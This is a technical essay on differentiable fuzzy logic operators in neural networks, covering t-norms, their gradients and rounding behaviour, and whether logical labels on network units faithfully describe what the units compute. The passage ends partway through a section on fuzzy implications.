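# Do Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators Give Faithful Readings of What a Network Computes?

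## Fuzzy logic in neural networks and what a faithful label would be

Fuzzy logic is a family of logics that give each statement a truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true), so a statement can be partly true. Logicians use it for words without sharp boundaries, such as "tall" or "hot". Machine-learning researchers use it because its versions of "and", "or", "not" and "if a then c" are functions on numbers, so a neural network can contain them and still learn from examples. In some of these networks, a single unit has a label, which is a logical formula, such as "A and not B", that the unit supposedly computes. The label may explain the unit, but a designer can write it before training starts, and what the unit does afterwards depends on the training.

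Fuzzy truth values and probabilities both run from 0 to 1, but they measure different things. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025), a survey of ways to combine logic with networks, explains that in fuzzy logic the world itself is vague, so "it is hot" may be true to degree 0.7. In probabilistic logic, it is either hot or not, and 0.7 is the chance that it is. When a network outputs a number between 0 and 1, the number alone does not determine which reading applies.

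### Continuous connectives

Networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how the error, or loss, would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Classical "and" does not provide a useful derivative for this. Suppose a unit rounds its two inputs to 0 or 1 and then applies "and". The output stays the same as an input moves from 0.6 to 0.9, and may jump when the input crosses 0.5. The derivative is zero except at a jump, where it does not exist. The usual remedy, which *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) describes for networks made of logic gates, is to replace each connective with a continuous function that agrees with it on 0 and 1, such as the product A·B for "A and B". The chain rule can then carry a derivative from the truth value of a whole formula back through every connective to the weights.

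The product is one choice among many. The standard account of what any such function must satisfy appears in the work of van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*. Negation is simple: "not a" has the truth value 1 − a. For "and" they use a t-norm, which is any function T that takes two truth values to one and meets four conditions:

- order does not matter: T(a, b) = T(b, a);
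- grouping does not matter: T(a, T(b, c)) = T(T(a, b), c);
- raising an input never lowers the output;
- combining with full truth changes nothing: T(a, 1) = a.

These conditions force every t-norm to match the classical truth table when both inputs are 0 or 1, but they allow many different outputs for intermediate values. The three main t-norms are the Gödel t-norm, which returns the smaller input; the product; and the Łukasiewicz t-norm, max(a + b − 1, 0). Their outputs differ for almost all intermediate values.

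A t-conorm S generalizes "or". Each t-norm T has a matching t-conorm, S(a, b) = 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b), because "a or b" means that a and b are not both false. A fuzzy implication I(a, c) generalizes "if a then c". It is non-increasing in a and non-decreasing in c, and it equals 1 when a and c are both 0 or both 1, and 0 when a is 1 and c is 0. One common construction defines it as "not a, or c". An aggregator generalizes "for all" or "there exists" by combining any number of truth values into one. It returns 1 when every input is 1 and 0 when every input is 0, and raising an input never lowers the output. Applying a t-norm repeatedly across a list of truth values gives one version of "for all".

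If A = 0.9, B = 0.3 and the t-norm is the product, then "A and B" has the truth value 0.27 and "A and not B" has 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. "A or B" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.93, and "if A then B", read as "not A, or B", is 0.37. Raising B by 0.1 raises "A and B" by 0.09, while raising A by 0.1 raises it by only 0.03, so a training step that favours "A and B" mostly raises B. In classical logic, with A true and B false, "A and not B" would be true. Here its value is only 0.63 because B is not very close to 0. Truth values close to 0 or 1 are called crisp, and the crisper the inputs, the closer the arithmetic is to ordinary logic.

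### Where the operators sit

Researchers use these functions in three different places, and a label attaches to something different in each.

One place to use fuzzy logic is the loss, where a formula outside the network scores the network's outputs. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example of a picture with two objects and the rule that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. The network returns 0.9 for "the first object is a chair", 0.95 for "the second is part of the first", 0.5 for "the second is a cushion" and 0.1 for "the second is an armrest". With product operators, the rule is true to degree 0.612. Its derivative is largest with respect to "the second is a cushion" (0.766, against 0.426 for "armrest"), so training raises that truth value most, even though nobody told the network what the second object was. The labels in this arrangement belong to predicates, which are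 named properties or relations, such as "cushion", whose truth values a neural network computes. Logic tensor networks are a well-known framework of this kind. Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2025) note in *T-ILR* that methods which put logic in the loss typically do not keep the constraints when the network is in use after training.

The operators can also be a permanent part of the architecture. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) rebuilt part of a small language model so that some hidden units, called set-operator units, compute A·B or A·(1 − B). Each operand is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, passed through a sigmoid function to give a value between 0 and 1. Oskin fixed the multiplication by design, while training determined what A and B respond to. An older approach set the weights by hand so that the whole network provably implemented a given set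 of rules. D'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that the proof covers only the network as built, and that further training on data may erase the rules.

In the third arrangement, training determines which connectives the network uses. Two true-or-false inputs have four combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are sixteen possible gates. *Mind the Gap* (2025) explains that each neuron in a differentiable logic gate network holds sixteen scores, turns them into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of sixteen continuous gates. After training, the designer keeps the gate with the highest score and discards the rest. Suppose a trained neuron gives "and" a weight of 0.6 and "or" a weight of 0.4. For the inputs 0.9 and 0.3 it outputs 0.6 × 0.27 + 0.4 × 0.93, about 0.53, which matches neither gate's output. The label "and" becomes exact only after the other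 gates are discarded, and it then describes a different network, which may perform worse.

### Why an overseer would want the labels

Someone responsible for an AI system's safety may want to know what its parts do, not just whether its answers look right. The common approach is to fit a second model to the first. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, is a network that learns to rewrite another network's internal activity as a combination of a few directions, which people then try to name. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) concedes that good explainers of this sort exist but objects that people must understand the explainer before they can understand the model.

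Natural language autoencoders, a newer method, make the objection more pressing. One copy of a language model describes an internal state in English, another copy rebuilds the state from the description, and training rewards a close match between the original and rebuilt states. Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a description can contain enough information to identify the right state while being wrong about what that state does.

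Anyone who has A and B can calculate the output of a unit that computes A·(1 − B) by hand, without such an interpreter. This advantage covers only the last step. In Oskin's language model, A and B are each a weighted sum of 768 numbers, and an overseer can't tell from the formula what those sums represent.

### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst case in this situation, worse than having no explanation.

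Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's warnings apply to logical labels. First, asking people whether an explanation looks sensible measures only its plausibility, and a tidy formula with an English word for each operand will nearly always look sensible. Second, the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be tested by the same methods as any other claim. Their example is attention, the mechanism that weights some words of a text more than others. Researchers had regarded the weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that view. A connective built into the architecture should therefore also be tested before it is accepted as an explanation.

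They also want faithfulness measured in degrees, because critics can find a counterexample to almost any explanation. An explanation may be good enough for one task or region of inputs and poor for another. A graded measure suits fuzzy units because the same unit can receive crisp inputs on one sentence and intermediate ones on the next.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation also match the model's internal mechanism. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), by Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, turns this into a condition on each component, whose explanation must be enough to reconstruct the function it computes to within a chosen tolerance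 ε. A match on naturally occurring data shows that the label fits what the component usually does, while a match that survives deliberate changes to internal values is evidence about causes. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues also warn that labels based only on a model's structure may not reflect what its parts do. There is still no agreed way to measure faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model.

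Even a precise description of a logical unit's arithmetic does not settle which logical operation it implements. D'Avila Garcez and Odense mention a simple network that implements "and" or "or" depending on how one groups its states. The product A·B shows how this can happen. It is "and" if 1 means true, but "or" if 0 means true for both the inputs and the output, because the output is 0 whenever either input is. Both labels fit the numbers perfectly, so only the meaning of the inputs and the use of the output can favour one over the other. A label is therefore faithful, in the sense that matters to an overseer, when it correctly describes both what the unit computes and how the network uses it.

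### Four questions about a label

That definition breaks down into four questions, and a good answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

The formula in the architecture does not guarantee that a unit computes the connective it is named for. If the operand B settles at one half for every input, as can happen in Oskin's set-operator units, then A·B and A·(1 − B) both equal A/2, so two units with opposite labels compute the same function.

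The operands may not mean what they are called, even when the connectives work perfectly. A network that trains only on the rule about chairs could satisfy it completely by labeling every object a cushion. This is a crude case of a reasoning shortcut, a solution that satisfies the rules while its predicates mean something other than their names.

A logical label is faithful only if the unit operates in the range where the label holds. The t-norm conditions guarantee agreement with classical logic only at 0 and 1. For logic gate networks, *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) notes that the error from treating a continuous gate as a Boolean one vanishes when the inputs are binary. At intermediate values, the results can be odd. De Smet and De Raedt's *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a rule that happiness requires a coffee or a publication.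 Under Łukasiewicz logic, a half-true coffee and a half-true publication fully satisfy the rule, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Intermediate values can also be common. In a fuzzy layer trained without pressure towards crispness, *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) found that only about half of the operand values lay within 0.1 of 0 or 1.

For a label to be faithful, the rest of the network must also use the unit as labelled. A unit might compute "A and not B" exactly, on crisp and well-named operands, while other units cancel its contribution so that deleting it changes nothing. Large-scale cancellation is normal. Across the eighteen models in *Through the Looking Glass*, the contributions against the predicted word were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. The architecture does not prevent this. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) describes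 its design principle as constraining what a unit detects but not what it writes into the rest of the model.

The fourth question requires an intervention, which is a test that changes an internal value and checks whether the output changes as the label implies. Šekrst and Geld describe an intervention on the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model output "Austin", and an internal feature that researchers had labelled "Texas" became active as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model output "Sacramento".

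## And, or and not: values, broken laws and gradients

If a label joins ten conditions with "and" and each condition has the truth value 0.85, the Gödel t-norm returns the smallest value, 0.85, and the product t-norm returns about 0.20. The Łukasiewicz t-norm, which for n operands is max(a₁ + ... + aₙ − (n − 1), 0), returns max(8.5 − 9, 0) = 0. A reader who sees only the label can't tell whether the unit's output will be high, low or zero.

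The minimum is the truth value of the weakest condition, however many others there are. The Łukasiewicz t-norm subtracts every condition's shortfall from 1, and gives 0 if the shortfalls total 1 or more. Here each of the ten conditions is 0.15 short of full truth, so the total is 1.5 and the result is 0. The product always lies between the Łukasiewicz value and the minimum. Truth values are not probabilities, but suppose each condition had a 0.85 chance of holding. The chance that all ten held would be 0.20 (the product) if the conditions were independent, 0.85 (the minimum) if they always held or failed together, and 0 (the Łukasiewicz value) if their failures overlapped so little that at least one condition failed every time.

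"Or" mirrors "and". The matching t-conorms are the maximum, a + b − a·b for the product, and min(a + b, 1) for Łukasiewicz. Joining ten statements at 0.15 each with "or" gives 0.15, 0.80 and 1 respectively, so under Łukasiewicz an "or" of ten mostly false statements is completely true.

Van Krieken and colleagues also examine some less common t-norms. The Yager family has an adjustable exponent p and is defined by max(1 − ((1 − a)^p + (1 − b)^p)^(1/p), 0). It equals the Łukasiewicz t-norm at p = 1 and approaches the minimum as p grows. With p = 2, the ten conditions give 0.53. The nilpotent minimum returns the smaller input if the two inputs add up to more than 1, and returns 0 otherwise. It gives 0.85 for the ten conditions, but its output can drop abruptly to 0 when the sum of the inputs falls to 1. Inputs of 0.85 and 0.16 give 0.16, while 0.85 and 0.15 give 0.

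### Which classical laws survive

Classical logic has laws that hold for all statements, such as the law that "p and not p" is false. The table shows what happens to five of these laws when every statement has the value 0.5 and "not p" is defined as 1 − p.

| Classical law | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| "p and p" equals p | holds | 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 0 instead of 0.5 |
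| "p and not p" equals 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | holds |
| "p or not p" equals 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | holds |
| "p and (q or r)" equals "(p and q) or (p and r)" | holds | 0.375 against 0.4375 | 0.5 against 0 |
| "not (p and q)" equals "not p, or not q" | holds | holds | holds |

If "not p" is 1 − p, no t-norm can keep both the law that "p and p" equals p and the law that "p and not p" is always 0. Suppose that a t-norm T satisfies T(a, a) = a for every a, and take two truth values with a ≤ b. Raising an input never lowers the output, so a = T(a, a) ≤ T(a, b) ≤ T(a, 1) = a, which makes T(a, b) equal to a, the smaller of the two. The minimum is therefore the only t-norm that keeps the first law, and it breaks the second because it gives "p and not p" the value 0.5 when p is 0.5. *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search* (Daniele and van Krieken, 2025) cites a 1991 paper by Gupta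 and Qi for the general statement that no fuzzy logic has all the properties of classical logic.

Logicians can change the "not" instead. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) gives Gödel and product logic a strict negation, which is 1 when p is 0 and 0 otherwise. "p and not p" is then always 0, but "not not p" turns 0.5 into 1. The strict negation jumps at 0 and is flat everywhere else, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Another option is to have two kinds of "and". The paper's version of Łukasiewicz logic has both the t-norm, under which "p and not p" is always 0, and the minimum, under which "p and p" equals p. The word "and" in a label does not specify which of the two a unit computes.

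Because some laws fail, formulas that are equivalent in classical logic can have different truth values. For example, "B" is classically equivalent to "(B and A) or (B and not A)". With A = 0.6 and B = 0.9, the longer formula is 0.6 under the minimum and maximum, about 0.71 under the product and 0.8 under Łukasiewicz. "A or B, but not both" can also be written in two ways. With A = 0.9 and B = 0.3, "(A or B) and not (A and B)" is 0.68 under the product and 0.8 under Łukasiewicz, while "(A and not B) or (B and not A)" is 0.64 under the product and 0.6 under Łukasiewicz. Anyone who simplifies a label with ordinary Boolean algebra may therefore get a formula that no longer predicts the unit's output.

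*Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) measures how far these logics stray from classical logic on average. It takes a list of tautologies, formulas that are always true in classical logic, and computes each one's average truth value when its parts range evenly from 0 to 1. For "p or not p", the product logic gives 1 − p(1 − p), which averages 5/6, or about 0.83. The logic built on the minimum and maximum averages 0.75, and Łukasiewicz logic averages 1. Łukasiewicz logic scores best overall, with an average of 1 on most of the tautologies in the paper's table. The exceptions include "p is equivalent to p and p", at 0.75. The minimum and maximum logic never reaches 1 and mostly stays between 0.75 and 0.79. Many of the formulas contain an implication, so these scores depend on the choice of implication as well as on "and" and "or".

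### Rounding before or after the operation

The minimum is in one respect the most logical of the three, although its low averages make it look like the least. Suppose we round every truth value above one half to 1 and every value below it to 0, leaving aside exactly one half for now. The minimum of a and b is above one half exactly when both of them are, the maximum is above one half exactly when at least one of them is, and 1 − a is above one half exactly when a is below it. For each operation, then, rounding the inputs and applying Boolean logic gives the same result as applying the operation and rounding its output. Since a formula is a chain of these operations, the same holds for formulas of any size.

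Daniele and van Krieken prove this for the numbers that a network produces before a sigmoid maps them to the range from 0 to 1. On that scale 0 corresponds to one half, negation changes the sign, and rounding keeps only the sign. Their proof has to exclude 0, just as the argument above excludes one half, because if p is exactly one half then so is "not p", and rounding gives both the same value.

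Under the minimum and maximum, every tautology rounds to true, ties aside, so the score of 0.75 that Medina Grespan and colleagues give for "p or not p" is an average of values that all lie at or above one half. Under the product, a tautology can round to false. For example, when p, q and r are all 0.6, "p or not p", "q or not q" and "r or not r" each have the value 0.76, but joining them with "and" gives a tautology with the value 0.44.

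Even a single fuzzy "and" can differ from Boolean "and" once values are rounded. Two operands at 0.7 both round to true, but their product (0.49) and their Łukasiewicz value (0.4) both round to false. In effect, the unit computes "and" with a stricter threshold than one half, and the threshold rises with the number of operands. For two equal operands, the product exceeds one half only if each is above about 0.71, and for ten only if each is above about 0.93. The Łukasiewicz thresholds are 0.75 and 0.95.

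For each operator, these errors go in one direction. No t-norm exceeds the smaller of its inputs, so a high output from an "and" guarantees that every input is at least as high, but a low output may come from inputs that are all fairly true. An overseer could therefore trust a product unit labelled "A and B" more when its output is high than when it is low. An "or" errs in the opposite direction, so two statements at 0.3 give 0.51 under the product, which rounds to true. When a formula mixes "and", "or" and "not", errors can go either way.

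The nilpotent minimum passes the same rounding test as Gödel logic, which Daniele and van Krieken present as a remarkable exception among fuzzy logics. If both inputs are above one half, they add up to more than 1, and the function returns the smaller one. If either input is below one half, the output is too. The nilpotent minimum even keeps "p and not p" at 0. The drawbacks are that its output jumps from 0 to the smaller input as the sum of the inputs passes 1, and that it loses the law that "p and p" equals p whenever p is one half or less.

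The choice of t-norm matters much less when the operands are close to 0 or 1. Suppose that each of n operands is at least 1 − ε. Their sum is at least n − nε, so the Łukasiewicz value is at least 1 − nε. The product is never below the Łukasiewicz value, because a·b − (a + b − 1) = (1 − a)(1 − b), which can't be negative. Both values are therefore within nε of 1. If one of the operands is within ε of 0, the output is at most ε. Rounding is safe whenever nε is below one half, so ten operands must each be above 0.95. At 0.85, nε is 1.5 and the guarantee no longer holds.

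The bound extends to whole formulas. Except for the nilpotent minimum, none of these functions changes by more than its input does, so a formula's distance from its Boolean value is at most the sum of its operands' distances from 0 or 1, counting an operand each time it appears. A short formula on crisp operands therefore stays close to its Boolean value under any of the three t-norms, but a long one may not. In the fuzzy layer from *Legible-by-Construction*, about half of the operand values were within 0.1 of 0 or 1. A two-operand unit is off by at most 0.2 when both operands are in that range, which would happen only about a quarter of the time if the two were crisp independently of each other.

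### Where the gradient goes

A function can round perfectly and still be hard to train. The derivative of the minimum is 1 for the lowest operand and 0 for the others, so a training step on ten conditions changes only one. Van Krieken and colleagues call such functions single-passing and prove that a formula made entirely of them is single-passing too. The computer therefore evaluates the whole formula, however long, and then adjusts one statement. They also worry about rules with exceptions. If "all ravens are black" is an "and" over many birds, the lowest truth value may belong to a raven painted red, and the gradient then pushes the network away from a correct observation.

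Adjusting one statement at a time can also get stuck. For example, "(A or B) and not B" is true only when A is true and B is false. If A starts at 0.3 and B at 0.6, "A or B" is 0.6 and "not B" is 0.4, so the gradient lowers B. Once B drops below one half, "A or B" becomes the smaller part, and since B is still larger than A, the gradient raises B again. B keeps crossing one half and A never moves, although raising A would solve the problem. Van Krieken and colleagues tested for a similar problem with "(a or b) and (not a or c)", and gradient ascent from random starting values found a solution in 88.8% of cases. One half, where B gets stuck, is also the worst value for a label, because it is the only value at which the rounding result does not apply.

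The problem with the Łukasiewicz t-norm is its flat region. The derivative with respect to every operand is 1 when the operands' shortfalls from 1 add up to less than 1, and 0 otherwise. With n operands, the region with a nonzero gradient takes up 1/n! of the input space, which is a half for two operands, a sixth for three, and one part in 3,628,800 for ten. The ten conditions at 0.85 lie outside this region, so training would leave them unchanged. Their average would have to be above 0.9 for the first step to have any effect.

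The fraction 1/n! is calculated as if all points of the cube were equally likely, which is not true of a trained network's outputs. But it is a fair guide to the start of training, when a network has not yet learned to give high values to anything. Medina Grespan and colleagues found that their networks received almost no gradient from the Łukasiewicz "and" and did not update. To train them, they dropped the t-norm and maximized the plain sum of the truth values, which has the same slope everywhere.

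Neither the minimum nor the Łukasiewicz operator is better on every formula. In one direct comparison, on "(a and b) or (c and not a)", van Krieken and colleagues found that gradient ascent always reaches a solution with the minimum and maximum, but reaches one from about 83.5% of random starts with the Łukasiewicz operators.

The product has a gradient almost everywhere, but it can be tiny. The derivative with respect to one operand is the product of all the others. For ten conditions, that is 0.85⁹, or about 0.23, if each is at 0.85, and about 0.002 if each is at 0.5. Van Krieken and colleagues object that this is backwards for learning, because the gradient of "a and b" is smallest when both operands are low, which is when the statement is most clearly false. The table compares the five functions on the ten conditions.

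| "And" over ten conditions at 0.85 | Value | Derivative for each condition | Share of all inputs with a gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.85 | 1 for one, 0 for nine | practically all |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.23 | practically all |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | 1 in 3,628,800 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 0.53 | 0.32 | about 1 in 400 |
| Nilpotent minimum | 0.85 | 1 for one, 0 for nine | 1 in 512 |

The standard remedy for the product is to maximize its logarithm, which is the sum of the operands' logarithms. The logarithm always rises with the product, so the same truth values maximize both. The derivative with respect to an operand x becomes 1/x, which doesn't depend on the other operands and is largest for the conditions furthest from true, about 1.2 at 0.85 and 10 at 0.1. Using the sum also avoids multiplying thousands of small numbers, which soon gives a result too small for a computer to store.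 When the operands are a network's probabilities for the correct answers, the log-product is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed, so many people already train with the product t-norm without knowing the term.

Taking the logarithm helps only at the outermost level of a formula. The log-product ranges from minus infinity to 0, so it is not a truth value, and van Krieken and colleagues use it only where no other connective takes the result as input. It doesn't help with the product's "or", because the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms. It also doesn't help when a hidden unit computes A·B and passes the result to later layers, because the gradient for A is still multiplied by B.

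### The sigmoid's own flat ends

The operands usually come from a sigmoid, whose slope at output a is a(1 − a). This slope is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at a = 0.01 or 0.99. The sigmoid is saturated where it is so flat that almost no gradient passes through it. Because this happens before the "and" is applied, changing the t-norm may not fix it.

Suppose that one condition is wrongly at 0.01 and the other nine are at 0.85. With the minimum, the gradient goes to the false condition at full strength, but the sigmoid then shrinks it to about 0.01. With the plain product, the nine other conditions shrink it further, to about 0.002. With the logarithm of the product, the derivative is 1/a, which multiplied by the sigmoid's slope of a(1 − a) gives 1 − a, or 0.99. A condition that is wrongly false therefore gets nearly the full signal, which fades only as the condition becomes true. Daniele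 and van Krieken avoid the problem in another way, by taking minimums and maximums of the numbers before they go into the sigmoid. The gradient there is always 1 or −1 for the one statement that receives it.

Outside these two arrangements, crispness makes the unit slow to correct if training has pushed an operand to the wrong end of its range.

### Adding noise to the minimum

Since the minimum changes one statement at a time, Daniele and van Krieken describe training on it as a search through true-or-false assignments. They study the satisfiability problem (SAT), where the task is to find an assignment that makes every clause in a list true. An example of a clause is "A or not B or C". They prove that while some clause is false, each gradient step acts on one statement in a false clause and pushes it towards the opposite value. Once every clause is true, further steps do not change the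 rounded values. Some older SAT programs work this way. The minimum's advantage over the other operators is that one can identify the changing statement and the clause responsible at every training step.

Such programs also get stuck, and randomness can help. In a method they call the Gödel Trick, Daniele and van Krieken add random noise to every truth value during training before they evaluate the formula, so that a statement the gradient would never have reached sometimes has the lowest value. They tuned the learning rate and momentum separately for each method on an easy set of problems, and dropped Łukasiewicz because it failed on all of them. They then made 100 runs on each problem in a public SAT library. On the library's random three-statement clauses, the plain minimum solved 0.9% of runs and the product 2.9%. Adding bell-shaped logistic noise to the minimum raised its rate to 25.0%,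 and adding evenly spread noise raised it to 74.5%. At least one of the 100 runs succeeded on 99.4% of these problems with evenly spread noise, compared with 11.5% for the plain minimum and 6.6% for the product.

Results were much poorer on some harder collections. The better version solved only 28.6% of planning problems, even when any successful run counted, and in one collection no method solved anything. SAT problems are also an extreme test because their clauses depend on one another tightly. The accuracy advantage almost disappears in Visual Sudoku, where a network receives 81 images of handwritten digits and learns only from whether the whole board is valid. Accuracy was 62.95% with noise and 61.19% without, a difference only slightly larger than the spread between runs, though training with noise took 8.5 minutes instead of 20.5. Most of the remaining error probably comes from reading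 the digits, because a network that reads each digit correctly 99.4% of the time gets all 81 right only about 61% of the time.

With logistic noise, the sigmoid of a statement's value is the probability that the statement rounds to true after the noise is added. Daniele and van Krieken prove that the probability of a whole formula rounding to true is then exactly what probability theory gives for independent statements. The same stored number therefore represents a degree of truth without noise and a probability with it. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) applies the same method to choices among several options, using Gumbel noise. This amounts to the Gumbel-max trick, a standard way to draw exact random samples from a list of options, whereas the popular Gumbel-softmax method only approximates such samples.

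Neither the rounding result nor the noise bears on whether the statements' names match their meanings. In Visual Sudoku, for example, swapping every 3 with every 5 leaves a valid board valid, so a network that learns only from validity cannot learn which digit is which. Daniele and van Krieken list reasoning shortcuts among the limitations of their method.

### Three properties that no "and" combines

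Researchers who train networks to satisfy formal specifications have designed their own differentiable logics as alternatives to the fuzzy t-norms. These logics translate a formula into a loss. In *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023) built a common language for differentiable logics, which differ on basics such as which numbers count as truth values. Fuzzy logics use the range from 0 to 1. A logic called DL2 uses penalties from 0 upwards, where 0 means true, and its "and" is addition. Varnai and Dimarogonas designed another for STL, a logic of signals over time. It uses all real numbers, positive for true and negative for false.

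DL2 is more similar to the fuzzy logics than it looks. If the penalty for a condition is its shortfall from 1, the ten conditions at 0.85 have a total penalty of 1.5, the same amount that the Łukasiewicz t-norm subtracts from 1. The t-norm then replaces any negative result with 0. DL2 has no such floor, so it has a gradient everywhere, like the sum that Medina Grespan and colleagues fell back on, but it has no value for "completely false". Ślusarz and colleagues point out that DL2's range of values severely restricts how it can treat "not".

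Varnai and Dimarogonas wanted an "and" in which improving any one condition improves the whole, a property they called shadow-lifting. Formally, when all the conditions have the same nonzero value, the derivative with respect to each must be positive. The minimum fails because it has no derivative at a tie, and the Łukasiewicz t-norm fails wherever it is flat. The product passes, but shadow-lifting doesn't require the derivative to be large enough to be useful. With ten conditions at 0.5, the product's derivative with respect to each is only about 0.002.

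Affeldt and colleagues report that Varnai and Dimarogonas also proved a limit. No "and" can have shadow-lifting, keep "p and p" equal to p, and give the same result however one groups three conditions. For a smooth "and" f of two operands, the conflict takes only a few lines to derive:

- Let u and v be the derivatives of f with respect to its left and right operands at a point where both equal a. Since f(a, a) = a for every a, u + v = 1.
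- Grouping doesn't matter, so f(a, f(a, b)) = f(f(a, a), b) = f(a, b). Differentiating with respect to b at b = a gives v² = v, so v is 0 or 1. The same argument on the other side shows that u is 0 or 1.
- Shadow-lifting requires both to be positive, so both are 1 and their sum is 2, which contradicts u + v = 1.

Every designer therefore has to give something up, and each choice affects how a label reads. The minimum lacks shadow-lifting. The product and DL2 lack the property that "p and p" equals p, so a condition written twice in a rule counts twice in training. With Varnai and Dimarogonas's "and", the result depends on how the inputs are grouped. When all values are positive, it is a weighted average in which a condition's weight falls exponentially as its value rises above the lowest one. Ten conditions at 0.85 give 0.85, and each has a derivative of 0.1, which is an attractive combination.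 But with values 1, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, and the sharpness setting at 1, "(A and B) and C" is about 1.27 while "A and (B and C)" is about 1.12. The label "A and B and C" is therefore ambiguous unless it also shows how the unit groups its inputs. Raising the sharpness setting brings the average closer to the minimum, and in the limit grouping stops mattering and shadow-lifting disappears.

Affeldt and colleagues checked these properties for seven logics with Rocq, a program that verifies proofs step by step, and found that none had all the properties they wanted. They name the product and DL2 as the most promising compromise between logical structure and ease of training. They also completed the original proof that the Varnai and Dimarogonas "and" has shadow-lifting, which had covered only one of two difficult cases. In their own earlier papers, they found that some comparisons between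 numbers had truth values outside the range from 0 to 1. This matters for labels because every guarantee about rounding assumes that operands stay in that range.

### Accuracy after training

Medina Grespan and colleagues then tested whether the logic that best preserves tautologies also trains the best networks. They wrote each learning task as one large formula, with an "and" over all the labelled examples and any additional rules, and maximized its truth value. One task was to divide sentences into phrases by tagging each word. Without additional rules, the formula's only connective is "and", so the comparison isolates how each logic defines "and". On the full training set, the F1 score, which balances missed phrases against false ones, was 89.2 for the product, 87.3 for Łukasiewicz and 85.3 for the minimum. With a tenth of the data, the gaps widened, with scores of 79.5, 76.5 and 70.3.

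The other task used images of handwritten digits. One network learned to recognize digits from labelled examples. Two more had to give the last digit of the sum and of the product of the digits in a pair of images, for which there were no labels. In one version, the digit network labelled 5,000 pairs and the other two learned from those labels, so again only "and" was involved. With 25,000 labelled digits, the average accuracy of the two arithmetic networks was 93.0% when "and" was the product operator, 91.3% when it was the minimum and 88.6% when it was Łukasiewicz.

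The product won both comparisons, even though Łukasiewicz was the best of the three on tautologies. The real gap is probably larger than the measured one, because both of the other operators were given help. Training with the minimum was unstable until Medina Grespan and colleagues started it from a network already trained with the product. The results for Łukasiewicz come from the plain sum that replaced it. The product also benefited from taking the logarithm, which turns it into the loss that most classifiers already use.

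When all three digit networks trained together under explicit rules with few labels, the choice of implication also made a large difference. With 1,000 labelled digits, two versions with the same product "and" but different implications reached 88.0% and 76.9% on the arithmetic. For scarce-data settings where results varied a lot, the researchers ran extra trials and averaged the best three, so these figures may be somewhat too high. They also had to tune how heavily the rules counted relative to the labelled examples. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, compared several logics where labels were scarce or indirect and found results broadly in line with earlier work. They warn that learning with such a logic adds a setting that is hard to tune and strongly affects how well the logic works. A ranking of operators can therefore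 partly reflect how well each was tuned.

These experiments all measure whether the network gives the right answers, not whether a truth value of 0.7 inside the trained network means what its label implies. The product, the operator that trains best, can give an "and" that rounds to false even when both operands round to true.

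## Implication: which side of a rule gets changed

The rule "if a then c" has a condition, a, and a conclusion, c. When a network's outputs break the rule, training can raise the truth value of c or lower that of a, and fuzzy implications differ in how they divide the correction between the two. In Medina Grespan and colleagues' digit arithmetic experiments, two training methods with the same "and" but different implications ended up eleven percentage points apart.

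### Two ways to build an implication

An S-implication reads "if a then c" as "not a, or c", with a t-conorm S for the "or":

I(a, c) = S(1 − a, c)

An R-implication is built from a t-norm T, a fuzzy version of "and". If the condition holds to degree a and the conclusion to degree c, the R-implication assigns the rule the largest degree b for which T(a, b) ≤ c. Here T(a, b) is the degree to which the conclusion can be inferred from the condition and the rule together. When a ≤ c, every R-implication equals 1, because T(a, 1) = a. When a > c, the product t-norm gives c/a, the largest b for which a·b ≤ c.

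The three main t-norms give five implications, because the two constructions coincide for Łukasiewicz.

| Implication | T-norm and construction | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | minimum, S | max(1 − a, c) |
| Reichenbach | product, S | 1 − a + a·c |
| Łukasiewicz | Łukasiewicz, S and R | min(1 − a + c, 1) |
| Gödel | minimum, R | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c |
| Goguen | product, R | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a |

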